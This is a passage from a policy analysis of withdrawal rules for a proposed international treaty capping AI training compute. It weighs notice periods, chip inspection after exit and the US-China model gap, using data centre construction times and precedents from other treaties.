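The legal dispute didn't stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. A state that has decided to leave will probably ignore a ruling that it cannot, so the treaty should limit what it can take with it. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. Their draft would let the council limit annual chip production, so that no party has a large surplus when it leaves. Parties could also agree that chips bought under the treaty stay under inspection after an exit. Investment treaties have a similar rule that protects existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. Enforcing the inspection rule against a state that expelled the inspectors would be much harder.

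### Four months' notice

Finke would allow members to withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. In the paper's example, a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. A member should be able to leave and resume its own work before that data centre opens. The fastest recent construction of a frontier data centre took about four months, so the notice period should be no longer than that.

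Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, holds the record. xAI built it in 122 days, according to the company's *Our gigafactory of compute*. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that xAI reused a closed factory, and that comparable clusters elsewhere took around 15 months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that the largest sites take from 1 to 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. On these figures, a member could usually wait much longer than four months.

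Finke assumes a cap near the scale of current frontier training. MIRI's limit is lower, at 10^24 FLOP, and a site with 1,000 H100 chips could complete a run of that size in a month. An outsider could fit out a site that small in an existing building, perhaps in weeks, so no practical notice period would be short enough.

Four months is a short notice period for a treaty. Koremenos and Nau (2010) examined 86 agreements with notice periods in *Exit, No Exit*, and four months falls at the 28th percentile, so roughly 70 per cent require longer. Helfer gives twelve and six months as the most common periods. The departing state must still obey the treaty during the notice period, and after leaving it remains responsible for any breach it committed while bound. A long period therefore discourages a state from leaving just to gain a sudden advantage, but it also delays a state that has good reason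 to leave.

Whether four months protects the other parties depends on who leaves. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The table shows how long China would take to catch up after leaving, assuming it does so at the usual pace and the United States keeps to the cap.

| China's gap | If China obeys the treaty during the notice period | If China secretly starts on the day it gives notice |
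|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 10 months |

If China were seven months behind and did no secret work during the notice period, the United States would have eleven months from the day of the notice before China caught up. The United States could also give its own notice the next day and keep almost all of its lead. If China were four months behind and worked secretly during the notice period, it would catch up on the day its exit took effect. Inspections during the notice period therefore matter more than the period's exact length.

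If the United States leaves, the notice period does little to help China. China could give notice too, but it would still be seven months behind when both were free to train. A longer period would not change that, because both would wait equally long. The treaty could instead free the remaining parties as soon as one gives notice, while keeping the departing state bound. With four months' notice, that could reduce China's gap to about three months. The United States would be unlikely to accept this rule, because leaving would then shrink its lead.

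The gap may also change. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) quoted a researcher who called it "narrow and fragile". In November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that it could reach nine months. After several years under a common cap, the two countries might be almost level. Either could then gain a lead by preparing first to leave, and four months would be too short for a rival that had not prepared.

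Two notice periods might work better than one. A state could leave after four months if the treaty body's inspectors confirmed that a non-member was building a large data centre, and otherwise only after twelve. Recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty suggest that states may leave because of a threat from a non-member. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave six months' notice because they feared Russia, which had never joined.
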